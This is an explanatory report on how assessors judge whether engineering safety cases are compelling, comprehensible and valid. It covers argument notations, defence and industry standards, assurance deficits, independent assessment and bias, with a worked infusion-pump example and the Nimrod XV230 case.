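# How to judge whether a safety case is compelling, comprehensible and valid

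## What a safety case is and how its argument is built

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Companies and public bodies write them for nuclear reactors, offshore oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and some medical devices, often because a regulator or customer requires one before the system enters service. An assurance case is the same kind of argument about any critical property, such as safety, security or reliability. UK defence standards require a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

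The definition has two qualifications, "safe enough" and "a given use". Tim Kelly (2003) explains both in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*. Nobody can achieve absolute safety, so a developer can argue only that the remaining risk is tolerable. Almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting (Kelly's example is a house brick), so the developer has to state the setting before arguing that the system is safe.

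### Who writes a case, who reads it and what rests on it

The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the safety case. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls this organisation the "dutyholder" and describes it as the case's owner and main user. Its engineers and managers use the case to find the operating limits, maintenance, staffing and training that the argument depends on. Independent reviewers also read the case, and the regulator may too. In this report, an assessor is any person or body that reviews a case someone else has written.

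The assessor's verdict can determine whether an operation may go ahead. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator may not run an oil or gas production platform off Britain until the authorities have accepted its safety case, and it must review the case every five years. British nuclear sites need an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. In the United States, makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids into a patient at a set rate, need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new model. They commonly apply by showing that it is as safe and effective as one already on the market. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that they present this material as a safety case. The agency turned to the method after a run of recalls and injuries,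 many of which it attributed to design faults that manufacturers could have corrected before sale.

### Rules that list the evidence

The older way to approve a dangerous system is to write rules and check that its maker followed them. Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) traces this approach back through the nineteenth century. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, suffocating 204 miners. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two outlets. Boiler makers learned to drill rivet holes instead of punching them. Rules like these work well against the kinds of accident that have already happened but badly against new kinds.

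Modern standards leave developers more room. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. The manufacturer supplies evidence for each but decides how to write its programs. The guidelines don't explain how the objectives contribute to safety. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, tried to reconstruct that reasoning for one short section, on reviewing the software's high-level requirements. Two kinds of objective had a clear role. One ensures that everything the aircraft system needs appears correctly in the software requirements, and the other that the requirements contain nothing extra. Five further objectives had no obvious role. One was that the requirements be verifiable, and Rushby's best guess was that this makes the other checks more trustworthy.

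The gap matters most to a developer with a new technique. DO-178C permits alternative methods if the developer supplies a rationale that they meet the safety objectives, but it was published without a rationale for the standard methods that the developer could use for comparison. In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and must explain why it is enough.

Unexplained rules can still be good rules. Rushby reported that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, though they had traced some to the requirements themselves. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra advocate explicit arguments in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, but they grant that the implicit approach works well where technology is stable and experience is long. Rules also get more scrutiny, because a whole industry argues over a standard, whereas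 a custom-made safety case may have no outside reader except the regulator. This lack of scrutiny is Rushby's largest worry about safety cases, so he would have most developers start from templates that the community has already examined.

The Robens Report of 1972 argued that those who create a risk should control it and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods, and British regulators moved in that direction. The offshore industry changed only after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. This before-and-after figure covers only one industry and doesn't separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes operators made after the disaster.

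These early cases did not always contain an explicit argument. Engineers came up with the idea of requiring one in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown relied on computers. Their existing safety cases were narratives about the plant, and they found no good way to fit computers into them, so they required an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. The practice spread slowly. A quarter of a century later, Kelly described cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost nothing on what the analysis was meant to show.

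### Claims, argument steps and evidence

A modern safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument steps. A claim is a statement, either true or false, that the reader is asked to accept. Evidence is what the developer observed or produced, such as test results, analyses, inspection records and field data. An argument step is a single inference from evidence or lower claims (subclaims) to the claim they support. The conclusion of one step becomes a premise of the next, until the steps reach the top claim, which is the conclusion of the whole case.

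From here on, this report uses an invented example, which is far shorter than a real safety case for an infusion pump. The top claim is that a hospital infusion pump will not give a dangerous overdose on adult wards. The developer identifies three hazards and claims that each is controlled, meaning that it will not lead to a dangerous overdose, alone or in combination with another.

| Hazard | How the pump controls it | Evidence |
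|---|---|---|
| A nurse enters the wrong rate | The pump refuses any rate above a limit set for each drug | A trial in which nurses programmed the pump on a mock ward |
| Software runaway: a fault makes the program drive the motor too fast | A separate circuit cuts power to the motor | Tests in which engineers introduced faults on purpose |
| Free flow: gravity drains the bag into the patient | A valve clamps the tube when it leaves the pump | Bench tests with the bag hung as high as the stand allows |

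The case also needs a side-claim (a condition under which an argument step holds) that these three are the only hazards. It is easy to leave out, because an engineer who has just listed the hazards tends to assume the list is complete. FDA reviewers recommend a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. The FDA's tables of example hazards and their causes run to several pages, and it still tells manufacturers to look for more.

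Most developers draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and British engineers have used it for projects including the Eurofighter's avionics and London's Jubilee Line extension. The current definition is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Claims, called "goals", go in rectangles. A parallelogram holds the "strategy" that links a goal to the goals below it, and circles, called "solutions", refer to items of evidence. Arrows run down from each goal to whatever supports it. In the pump case, the top rectangle would lead to a strategy, "argument over each hazard", then to three rectangles, each with a circle beneath it. The side-claim would probably go in an oval marked A, for assumption; the standard's sample assumption, that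 all credible hazards have been identified, is worded almost identically. But the standard defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, so a developer who wants to give evidence that the hazard list is complete has to make that claim a goal.

Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) is the notation of Adelard, a British safety consultancy. It has fewer symbols than GSN, and its arrows run upwards, from support to claim. Its designers took the scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments into a claim, the facts offered for it, and a "warrant" that justifies the move from the facts to the claim. CAE's argument node holds the warrant and its backing. Its text can be long, because CAE users put more emphasis on justifying each step, while GSN users put more on the overall structure. The node is optional, since Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence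 (CAE)* allows an author to link claims directly where the approach is straightforward or well understood. Adelard has also defined a set of standard steps, such as splitting a claim by component or by operating environment, each with the side conditions it needs. Rushby was surprised that the set leaves out splitting by hazard, which is one of the most common steps in the field. The pump's argument would be the same in either notation. Neither notation makes an argument good, and the GSN standard states that drawing an argument does not establish its truth.

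### When the conclusion follows

In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The main step of the pump case is deductive, and a reader can check this without knowing anything about pumps. Suppose the pump did give a dangerous overdose on an adult ward. By the side-claim, one of the three hazards must have caused it. But by the three subclaims, none of those hazards will lead to a dangerous overdose. This is a contradiction, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the top claim.

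In an inductive step, the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Without the side-claim, the main step becomes inductive, because three controlled hazards are a reason to think the pump safe, but a fourth might exist. It is also inductive if "controlled" only means "made less likely". The steps at the bottom of the case, from evidence to subclaim, are inductive however carefully they are worded. Engineers may inject hundreds of faults and see the circuit cut the motor every time, but the next fault may still get past it. Nurses on a mock ward may respect dose limits that busy nurses on a real ward learn to bypass, a habit the FDA lists as a source of hazard.

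Whether a step in an argument is deductive can depend on the property being argued for. A program will generate no runtime errors if none of its components does, provided the components meet some conditions on how they fit together. Rushby points out that nobody could argue in the same way that an aircraft is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are safe.

In practice, most safety case authors expect their steps to be inductive and do not mark which ones are. The GSN standard defines a link between a goal and its subgoals as an assertion that the truth of the subgoals is sufficient to establish the goal. Read strictly, that describes a deductive step, yet Rushby counts GSN among the frameworks that endorse inductive reasoning. He wants authors to label every step in any case that is not fully deductive, and Assurance 2.0, the method he later developed with Robin Bloomfield, requires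 the steps to be deductive.

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true or, since assessors cannot directly check the truth of claims about a real system, justified well enough to accept as true. A true conclusion does not make an argument valid. Rushby gives the example "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is dead", where the conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises.

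The pump case fails in the opposite way. Suppose a nurse hangs a bag with ten times the concentration that the pump is set up for. The pump runs at the right rate, its software works correctly, and the tube stays clamped when it should, but the patient receives ten times the intended dose. The FDA's tables include this mistake, but the developer's list of three hazards does not. The side-claim is therefore false and the argument is unsound, though its inferences are as valid as before. Checking the logic would not have found the fault, because finding it required knowledge of how hospital wards work.

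### Two meanings of "valid"

Outside logic, people, including safety engineers, call almost anything valid if it is well founded. The FDA asks for "valid scientific evidence", although a test report is not an inference and so cannot be valid in the logician's sense. ONR wants a "valid safety case" behind each stage in the life of a nuclear plant, which seems to mean one that is sound in the ordinary sense and up to date. The GSN standard states, in effect, that assumptions must be valid for a claim to be valid, where a logician would write "true" both times. Bishop and colleagues define a safety case as providing a "convincing and valid argument", and either meaning could fit there because the word describes an argument.

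A case can be valid in one sense but not the other. A logician would call the pump case with the missing concentration hazard valid, but an engineer who knew about the hazard would not. A different pump might have only three hazards, with excellent evidence that each is controlled, but a developer who forgot to state that the list is complete. Many engineers would call that case valid, but a logician would not, because the conclusion does not follow from what is written. An assessor asked only whether a case is "valid" could reasonably accept either one and reject the other.

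## What the standards require and what they leave open

The UK Ministry of Defence puts safety requirements into its contracts through Defence Standard 00-56 (Def Stan 00-56), which gives the phrase "compelling, comprehensible and valid" contractual force. The standard contains a good deal about what belongs in a safety case but much less about how to tell whether a finished case has these three properties.

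### Where the words came from

Part of the phrase "compelling, comprehensible and valid" is older than its use in defence. The European Union sponsored the SHIP research project on major industrial hazards. The researchers started from software, where all faults are design faults because software doesn't wear out, and expected methods for handling such faults to work on the design of whole plants too. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) defined a safety case as documented evidence that makes a "convincing and valid argument" for a system's safety in a particular use and setting. Adelard, where both men worked, kept this definition in its 1998 manual on writing safety cases.

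The SHIP scheme came close to providing a test for "valid". Each argument uses a stated rule of inference, and Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish three kinds of argument. A deterministic argument is a logical proof, for example that a chemical plant never holds enough of two chemicals to form an explosive mass. A probabilistic argument combines figures such as component failure rates by statistical analysis. A qualitative argument applies an acceptance criterion, for instance that the designers followed an established set of design rules. An assessor can check whether each step follows its rule, and whether the author translated results properly between kinds of argument. For example, a proof that a subsystem has no design faults becomes a failure rate of zero in a probabilistic argument above it. A proof that a plant is safe as long as two feed pumps are available needs a separate calculation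 of the chance that they won't be.

This works least well for qualitative arguments, where the rule is itself the acceptance criterion and someone still has to decide whether it is the right one. Bishop and Bloomfield expected most safety cases to include important claims of this kind. They also worried about errors in the evidence and assumptions. Their simplest remedy was to give two independent chains of reasoning, either of which would be enough alone, so that the argument could withstand a single flaw.

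The Ministry of Defence released Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56 in January 2005. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes the change as a move away from mandating specific processes. Suppliers instead had to justify their systems with explicit arguments based on "compelling evidence". In 2007 the Ministry replaced this interim version with Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*. Under Issue 4, the contractor "shall" produce a safety case, which must be a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that provides "a compelling, comprehensible and ..." for the system's safety.

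The 2007 wording defines the safety case as an argument supported by evidence, whereas the 1995 SHIP definition made it a body of evidence that provides an argument. The 2007 wording also replaces "convincing" with "compelling" and adds "comprehensible". "Valid" now describes the case instead of the argument, which makes its meaning less definite, since logic defines what a valid argument is.

Issue 4 also gave some indication of how compelling a case has to be. It required the argument to be "commensurate with the potential risk posed by the system", and with the system's complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances, so a contractor could at least infer that a torpedo needs a stronger case than a winch.

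### The clauses of the 2023 edition

Issue 8 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) keeps the phrase "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The ministry changed every remaining "should" in the requirements to "shall", to avoid what it called "commercial ambiguity". Clause 10.2.2 obliges the contractor to ensure that the safety case meets all three criteria, so a contractor who delivers an incomprehensible case has formally broken the contract.

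The standard defines many terms, including "safe" ("freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm") and "counter-evidence" (evidence with the potential to refute a specific safety claim). It uses the words "compelling", "comprehensible" and "valid" to define a safety case, but does not define them. The section on safety cases no longer contains the 2007 sentence that tied the strength of the argument to the risk.

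Clause 10.2.11 also requires the contractor to demonstrate that the arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy", and the standard doesn't define these terms either. By "sound", the drafters probably meant something closer to "good" than to the logical sense of the word, because the clause applies it to evidence as well as to arguments. The logical sense would also include validity, which would make the earlier word "valid" redundant.

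Other clauses are more concrete. The contractor must provide objective evidence where practicable, and diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not compromise the whole argument. The diversity requirement is close to Bishop and Bloomfield's idea of an argument that withstands a single flaw. The contractor must also justify the methods used for hazard analysis and design. Clause 9.10.2 adds that the engineering work must be capable of detecting counter-evidence, and a note explains that it should be rigorous enough to find such evidence whenever the design fails to meet a safety requirement.

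Under these clauses, an assessor could fairly reject the infusion pump case for lack of diversity, because it has only one item of evidence for each hazard. If the developer then added a review of incident reports from hospitals that use a similar pump, the evidence would be more diverse, but the clause gives no way to tell whether it would be diverse enough. Similarly, an assessor can reject a case if the developer never looked for counter-evidence, but the clause doesn't specify how hard the developer has to look.

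The standard lists what a good safety case should contain. It also says the case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, but gives no test or threshold for these properties. An assessor can therefore reject a case because something on the list is missing, but can't accept one just because everything on the list is there.

Which clauses bind a contractor depends on the contract. Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which is guidance, has a table showing how far the ministry may adjust, or "tailor", each requirement. The clauses on objective evidence, diverse evidence, soundness and choice of methods would be the easiest to check, but they are all "tailorable", so the ministry can agree to revise or waive them if it can justify doing so. The clause requiring a safety case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid is only "partially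 tailorable". The stated reason is that the ministry may hire someone else to do the work.

The 2023 requirements contain only one note on comprehensibility, about whether to write one safety case or several. A single case might be less complex and so easier to understand, but it might also grow so large that nobody can follow it. The ministry recommends a single case where possible. The note doesn't specify who has to understand the case.

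Part 2 comes closest to a test of whether a case is compelling, because it asks for a challenge that a case can pass or fail. It advises that the safety case report, which summarises the case at a given moment, should include evidence that the robustness of the justification "has been challenged", and that the challenge should include a search for counter-evidence. But this is only advice, and the ministry does not say who should do the challenging or when they may stop.

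### Several meanings for each word

The words "compelling", "comprehensible" and "valid" each have several reasonable readings, so an assessor must decide what they mean. The table applies some of these readings to the developer's first version of the pump case, written before anyone noticed the missing concentration hazard.

| Word | What it could mean | Does the pump case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
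| Compelling | It persuades the people who review it | Yes, if they know no more about hospital wards than the developer does |
| Compelling | Its evidence is strong enough for the risk | Doubtful. A trial on a mock ward is thin evidence when an overdose can kill |
| Compelling | It has survived serious attempts to refute it | No. Nobody has tried, and the FDA's published hazard tables would have been enough to refute it |
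| Comprehensible | Its readers can follow the argument | Yes. A ward manager could follow it in a few minutes |
| Comprehensible | Its readers can check each claim against the evidence | Yes for an electronics engineer. No for the ward manager, who can't interpret the fault tests on the motor circuit |
| Valid | The top claim follows from the premises | Yes for the main step. No for the case as a whole, since the steps up from the evidence are inductive |
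| Valid | The premises are also true | No. The side-claim is false |
| Valid | It describes the pump as built and used today | Yes at first. No once the manufacturer changes the motor circuit without repeating the tests |

Two careful assessors could agree on every fact about the pump and still disagree about whether to accept its safety case. The developer couldn't predict the outcome without knowing which interpretation each assessor preferred.

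The standard's use of "valid" supports some readings better than others. Contractors must update the safety case after changes so that it "remains valid", meaning accurate and up to date. According to a note on traceability, losing the links between hazards and requirements can undermine "the validity of the hazard log, and hence the safety case", where "validity" means something like being well founded. The logician's reading has no clear support in the text.

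"Compelling" can be read in three ways. The 2007 sentence about commensurate arguments suggests that the evidence must be strong enough for the risk, and the 2023 advice about challenge suggests that the case must survive attempts to refute it. On the third reading, a compelling case is any case that persuades its reviewers. Few people would defend this reading, but it is the easiest to apply because assessors know whether they feel persuaded. Without an agreed test for the other two, an assessor who writes "I find this compelling" may mean only that they feel persuaded.

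### What a signature means

The ministry's own staff have a more detailed procedure in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online manual for managing safety when it buys equipment. The procedure repeats the definition from Def Stan 00-56 and then ranks arguments by type. It puts deductive arguments first, describing them as ones where the conclusion is implicit in the evidence. Inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, come second. Judgmental arguments, which rely on expert testimony or on custom and practice, come last.

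This ranking is a starting point for an assessor, but it would be a poor test of the pump case, where every step up from the evidence is inductive. The ranking also depends on the kind of argument and not its quality, so a deductive argument from a guessed premise would rank above an inductive argument from years of trouble-free use on real wards.

Under ASEMS, the project takes advice from "suitably competent individuals" to decide when the case is "sufficiently robust" that further analysis can stop. A case may range from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the extensive documentation behind a nuclear licence, so the ministry has an obvious reason to leave the decision to people who know the system.

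Several people then sign the safety case report, and the procedure specifies what each signature means. A signatory who "agrees" the report accepts that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. One who "endorses" it asserts that it meets the relevant policy, procedures and good practice. One who "authorises" it asserts that the project may issue it and accepts responsibility. Endorsement indirectly covers whether the case is compelling, comprehensible and valid, because the report must satisfy Def Stan 00-56. But no signatory has to state that the argument is compelling or valid, or explain why.

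Under the procedure, people should also challenge the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them", and anything that undermines an accepted argument puts the whole case in question. For large and complex systems, project teams must also apply a Safety Case Maturity Tool, which compares the report with a generic "ideal" safety case drawn from best practice. The procedure presents the tool as a way to find gaps, not as a pass mark. The comparison is only as good as the ideal, and a case could match the ideal section by section and still miss the tenfold concentration.

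### Other standards

Standards for other industries also require a safety case and leave its quality to human judgement. ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in road vehicles, treats the safety case as an argument for functional safety, supported by evidence from the development work. It doesn't use the words "compelling", "comprehensible" or "valid". It requires a review of the case, and the reviewer must be more independent of the project when the hazards are more serious. EN 50129, for railway signalling, describes the safety case as a documented demonstration that a product meets its specified safety requirements, and it prescribes the document's parts. Under EN 50129, an assessor has a narrower question to answer than under Def Stan 00-56, but must still judge whether the demonstration succeeds.

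UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, adopts the defence definition almost word for word and adds long lists of topics that the case must address. The lists help assessors find omissions like the one in the pump case, because they can include topics the developer never considered. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, a general standard for assurance cases, sets requirements for the structure and contents of a case, but its 2011 edition states that it sets none for the quality of the contents. None of these standards specifies how strong an argument must be to pass.

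### The attempt to fill the gap in 2009

Menon, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that Issue 4 of Def Stan 00-56 states what a contractor must achieve but not how, and that there was "a lack of clear guidance" on how to evaluate the result. The Ministry of Defence knew about this problem within two years of Issue 4. It asked the Software Systems Engineering Initiative at the University of York, which it funded, to write a Standard of Best Practice for judging whether software complied with the standard. The group finished the first version, which the paper describes, in August 2009. One of the paper's examples is the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team had struggled to determine whether the engine control software and the cockpit display software were safe.

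Menon and colleagues define a compelling argument as one that establishes sufficient confidence in its claims. It can't show with certainty that they are true, because nobody can have complete knowledge about a piece of software. They call the justifiable confidence in a claim its "assurance". An "assurance deficit" is any uncertainty or missing information that reduces that confidence. Deficits are almost inevitable, so the assessor has to decide which ones are acceptable.

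Their method for this has two stages. The assessor first works out how much the safety argument depends on the claim, and then how much the missing information would add to confidence in it. Together these give the impact of the deficit, which falls into one of three categories:

- **Broadly acceptable:** the impact is negligible and nobody need do more.
- **Tolerable:** the developer may leave the deficit only if the cost of removing it is out of proportion to the impact of leaving it.
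- **Intolerable:** no cost can justify leaving it.

The scheme copies British regulators' requirement that operators reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Menon and colleagues call their version "as confident as reasonably practicable".

The pump case has a deficit of this kind, because the developer doesn't know whether nurses on a real ward bypass the dose limits. The claim that they keep to the limits matters a great deal, since the limits are the pump's only protection against a wrong rate, and watching the nurses would add a lot of confidence. The deficit is therefore not broadly acceptable. The effort of a few weeks of observation is small compared with the harm from an overdose, so the developer ought to observe the ward. The method gives a definite answer and a reason that the developer could dispute.

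The method would not have found the missing concentration hazard unless somebody asked what the hazard analysis might have left out. Menon and colleagues tell authors to look for deficits at every step of building the argument. They also want evidence that authors searched for counter-evidence, because missing information may turn out to be counter-evidence. Both steps make the omission more likely to be found but don't guarantee it.

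The Standard of Best Practice also sets criteria for a manager deciding whether to accept a safety argument. The argument should address whether the software's safety requirements are complete and accurate, whether the software meets them, whether developers can trace them through the design, and whether the software and its development are of good enough quality. It should identify and justify every deficit and state every assumption. The evidence should be trustworthy, applicable and "sufficiently diverse". A manager who is not satisfied can ask for more work, send the developer back to repeat steps, or stop and move to an emergency phase to find other ways to contain the problem.

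These criteria are far more specific than "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but they still rely on judgements of sufficiency. The argument must provide "adequate assurance", and the evidence must "adequately support" the requirements. Menon and colleagues accept this, and argue that no form of argument can count as sufficient in general because the impact of a deficit depends on the particular system. They advise anyone who cannot reach a judgement to consult an expert. Their method breaks one large judgement into smaller ones that people can record and dispute. They explain its reasoning, but report no trial of whether two assessors using it would agree.

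The conference paper *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* (2009) offered a framework and vocabulary for discussing the factors that affect assurance, with sample discussions of how those factors interact. The ministry's suppliers seem to have wanted something firmer. Def Stan 00-55, an older standard for safety-related software, had become obsolete in April 2005, and people expected Def Stan 00-56 to provide the guidance instead. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that this guidance "has proved elusive" despite several attempts to produce it. The obsolete standard remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, and the ministry decided to bring it back in a new form.

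According to the Ministry of Defence's 2023 guidance, the new version uses "measurable objectives" and existing civil software standards. One of its principles is that confidence in the software's safety requirements should be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. The 2007 edition applied the same idea to the whole safety case.

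## The case for leaving the judgement to assessors

Goal-based regulation sets a result that an organisation must achieve and lets the organisation decide how. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 rebuilt Britain's workplace safety law on this basis. Def Stan 00-56 applies this approach to the safety argument as well as the system. The contractor must produce a compelling case, and competent people decide whether it has done so. Standards bodies have stated some of the reasons for this arrangement, and commentators have inferred others.

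### Reasons that standards bodies give

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, gives the fullest reasons for leaving the judgement to assessors. Before 1974, lawmakers wrote workplace rules for one industry or technology at a time, after accidents, and lacked the resources to keep them up to date with new technology. The authority also declines to prescribe a technique for building a case or to supply a model case, because people could fill in a model with little thought.

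It adds a reason specific to military flying. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline can each argue separately for their own part of safety because airliners fly in a stable, well-understood setting. Military aircraft refuel in the air, land on ships and fly low in bad weather, and the mix varies by aircraft type. The authority therefore wants a single argument for each aircraft that covers the machine, its people and its surroundings.

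The range is at least as wide at sea. *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, by Inge, Gardner and Brooking, describes a generic case for minor ship's parts. Its only specific content would be a list of the parts and a qualified person's record that this simple treatment suits them. A warship needs an argument about how its weapons, sensors and engines work together, and a threshold strict enough for that would be absurd for a spare part. Inge, who leads a ship safety team at the ministry's procurement organisation, and his colleagues also admit that this flexibility makes the requirement ambiguous, which wastes effort.

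The other stated reason is responsibility. Every military aircraft's safety case has a named owner, who is accountable for the risk to life. The Military Aviation Authority quotes Lord Cullen's view, from the Piper Alpha inquiry, that a safety case is how the operator demonstrates "to itself" that its activities are safe. If a standard contained a pass mark, a commander who accepted a dangerous aircraft could say in their defence that its case had passed. This is an argument against automatic acceptance, but it still allows criteria, just as a judge is personally responsible for a verdict but has to apply the law.

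### Reasons that commentators infer

Commentators first raised the worry about box-ticking, and the authority has since adopted it. Tim Kelly warned in 2008 that authors who argue through a standard clause by clause lose sight of whether the system is safe. Inge and colleagues saw a similar problem with the thirteen "risk control systems", such as documentation and crewing levels, that the defence maritime regulator recommends as topics. Authors are tempted to write roughly the same amount on each topic, even an irrelevant one.

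Fixed criteria may also go out of date. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) criticise schemes that prescribe how rigorous the checking must be for each level of danger, since these rest on experience with earlier technology. The two work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, and they tried to write a single assurance case for a self-steering ferry. They gave up because the argument needed too many parts and the companies sharing the work might not want to show each other the details. They then split the case into modules, and now recommend assessing the strength of each argument directly.

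They also offer a less flattering explanation for why they found little in standards about how strong an argument must be. The drafters "presumably" assumed that anyone who complied would end up with a strong one. If that is right, nobody decided to leave the question to assessors. Standards could also address it, since DNV's own recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, sets explicit requirements for the strength and objectivity of the knowledge in a case.

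The best reason for not writing a threshold is probably that there is no agreed theory of inductive argument, though standards bodies do not seem to have offered this reason. Most safety arguments are inductive, as Hawkins points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). A standard could require that the conclusion of a deductive step follow from its premises, but for an inductive step it would have to specify how much support is enough, and specialists disagree even about how to measure support. Some use probabilities, but McGeorge and Glomsrud reject these because nobody has an objective way to assign them. A ministry that wrote one theory into its contracts would be taking sides in an open dispute.

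This argument rules out a complete test but not a partial one, because an assessor doesn't need a theory of induction to reject a case that relies on equipment the system doesn't have. The argument from changing technology has a similar limit, since a requirement that every safeguard in the case exist on the real system will not go out of date.

### How assessors work without a pass mark

An independent safety assessor (ISA) is a person or team from outside a project who judges whether its system is safe. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) takes "compelling, comprehensible and valid" as the aim of a safety case and describes how to plan an assessment. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, hosts the guidance, but the views in it are the working group's own.

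Assessors begin by learning what the system does and where people will use it. They must be able to show that they know the technology, the setting and the kinds of argument safety cases contain, and they can bring in specialists to fill gaps. Only someone competent to plan the assessment should write the plan.

The assessor next decides how closely to examine the case, based on how likely it is to contain serious errors and on the worst harm the system could do. The assessor must not base this decision on the case's own risk figure. If the case contains a major error, the true risk may be far higher than that figure, and a light review chosen because of the figure would miss the error. Inexperience and experience can both be warning signs, because inexperienced developers make mistakes when the work is unfamiliar and experienced ones make them when they become complacent.

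The assessor then chooses how many strands of the argument to examine, how deeply to examine each one, and by what method. The working group pairs light checks with rigorous ones. The last column below shows the rigorous version applied to the infusion pump.

| What the assessor examines | Light check | Rigorous check | For the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | Informal assessment | Structured analysis of whether the list is complete and correct | Compare the list with the FDA's tables, which include the wrong concentration |
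| Tests | Are the results plausible? | Do the tests apply, what did they cover, and how did people run them? | Ask which faults the engineers left out when they tested the motor circuit |
| Other evidence | Is it plausible? | Compare it with independent data from the same environment | Compare the mock-ward trial with incident reports from real wards |

If the case lacks evidence at the depth the assessor planned, that counts against the case and does not excuse a shallower review. The assessor raises concerns with the developer early and revises the plan as findings come in. The developer may comment on the report but can't veto it. The assessor also has to support the verdict with argument and evidence, which a developer who disagrees can then dispute.

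An assessor who worked this way would probably find the pump's missing hazard, since an overdose can kill and the rigorous column would apply. Deciding whether the mock-ward trial is good enough would be harder. The working group tells assessors to look further when more is at stake, but not what level of evidence should satisfy them.

The Military Aviation Authority organises the work around the case's owner. The owner is the senior official responsible for the programme while the ministry is buying an aircraft, and the person accountable for operating the aircraft once it enters service. The owner has to cover five matters: the setting in which the aircraft flies, its hazards, its compliance with regulations, the reasons for confidence in the case, and the organisation's system for managing safety. Each matter comes with open questions that vary with the stage the aircraft has reached,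 such as whether actual or planned use departs from the intended use.

The owner also has to have the case independently checked. The authority lets the owner choose how, provided that commercial interests, colleagues or senior ranks do not unduly influence the checker. The owner then submits a report, and the authority accepts it and notes any corrections it wants. Owners of aircraft in service report again every year.

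Neither procedure does much about an assessor who already believes that the system is safe. This is the subject of one paper in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club published for authors and reviewers alike. It describes five biases:

- **Confirmation bias:** people look for and remember what supports their existing belief.
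- **Disconfirmation bias:** they scrutinise unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence without checking it.
- **Observer-expectancy effect:** they unconsciously misread data to get the result they expect.
- **Ostrich effect:** they ignore an obvious problem.
- **Conservatism bias:** they hold on to old evidence when new evidence contradicts it, as the pump's maker would by dismissing overdose reports because the bench tests went well.

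The group recommends inviting disagreement. It wants colleagues to ask "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", because the second question mostly draws answers from people who agree. It also wants authors to look for counter-evidence and include it in the case. It would change the definition of a safety case so that a case must present unbiased arguments for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system. On this view, a well-supported case showing that a system is not yet safe is a success, because people need to know this.

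This advice is sensible, but the support for it is modest. The group concedes that the research it draws on doesn't usually provide reliable ways to remove bias. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people can at best learn to recognise situations where mistakes are likely and try harder to avoid them when the stakes are high.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main evidence against trusting assessors is the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, which had a safety case, a customer to scrutinise it and an independent adviser. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

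Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems drew up the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team drew up the third. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The Military Aviation Authority now uses the safety case to teach people what can go wrong.

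| What the case claimed | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the zone where the fire later started | The zone had neither |
| A hot-air pipe called the cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it in flight to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation covered the hot pipes | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
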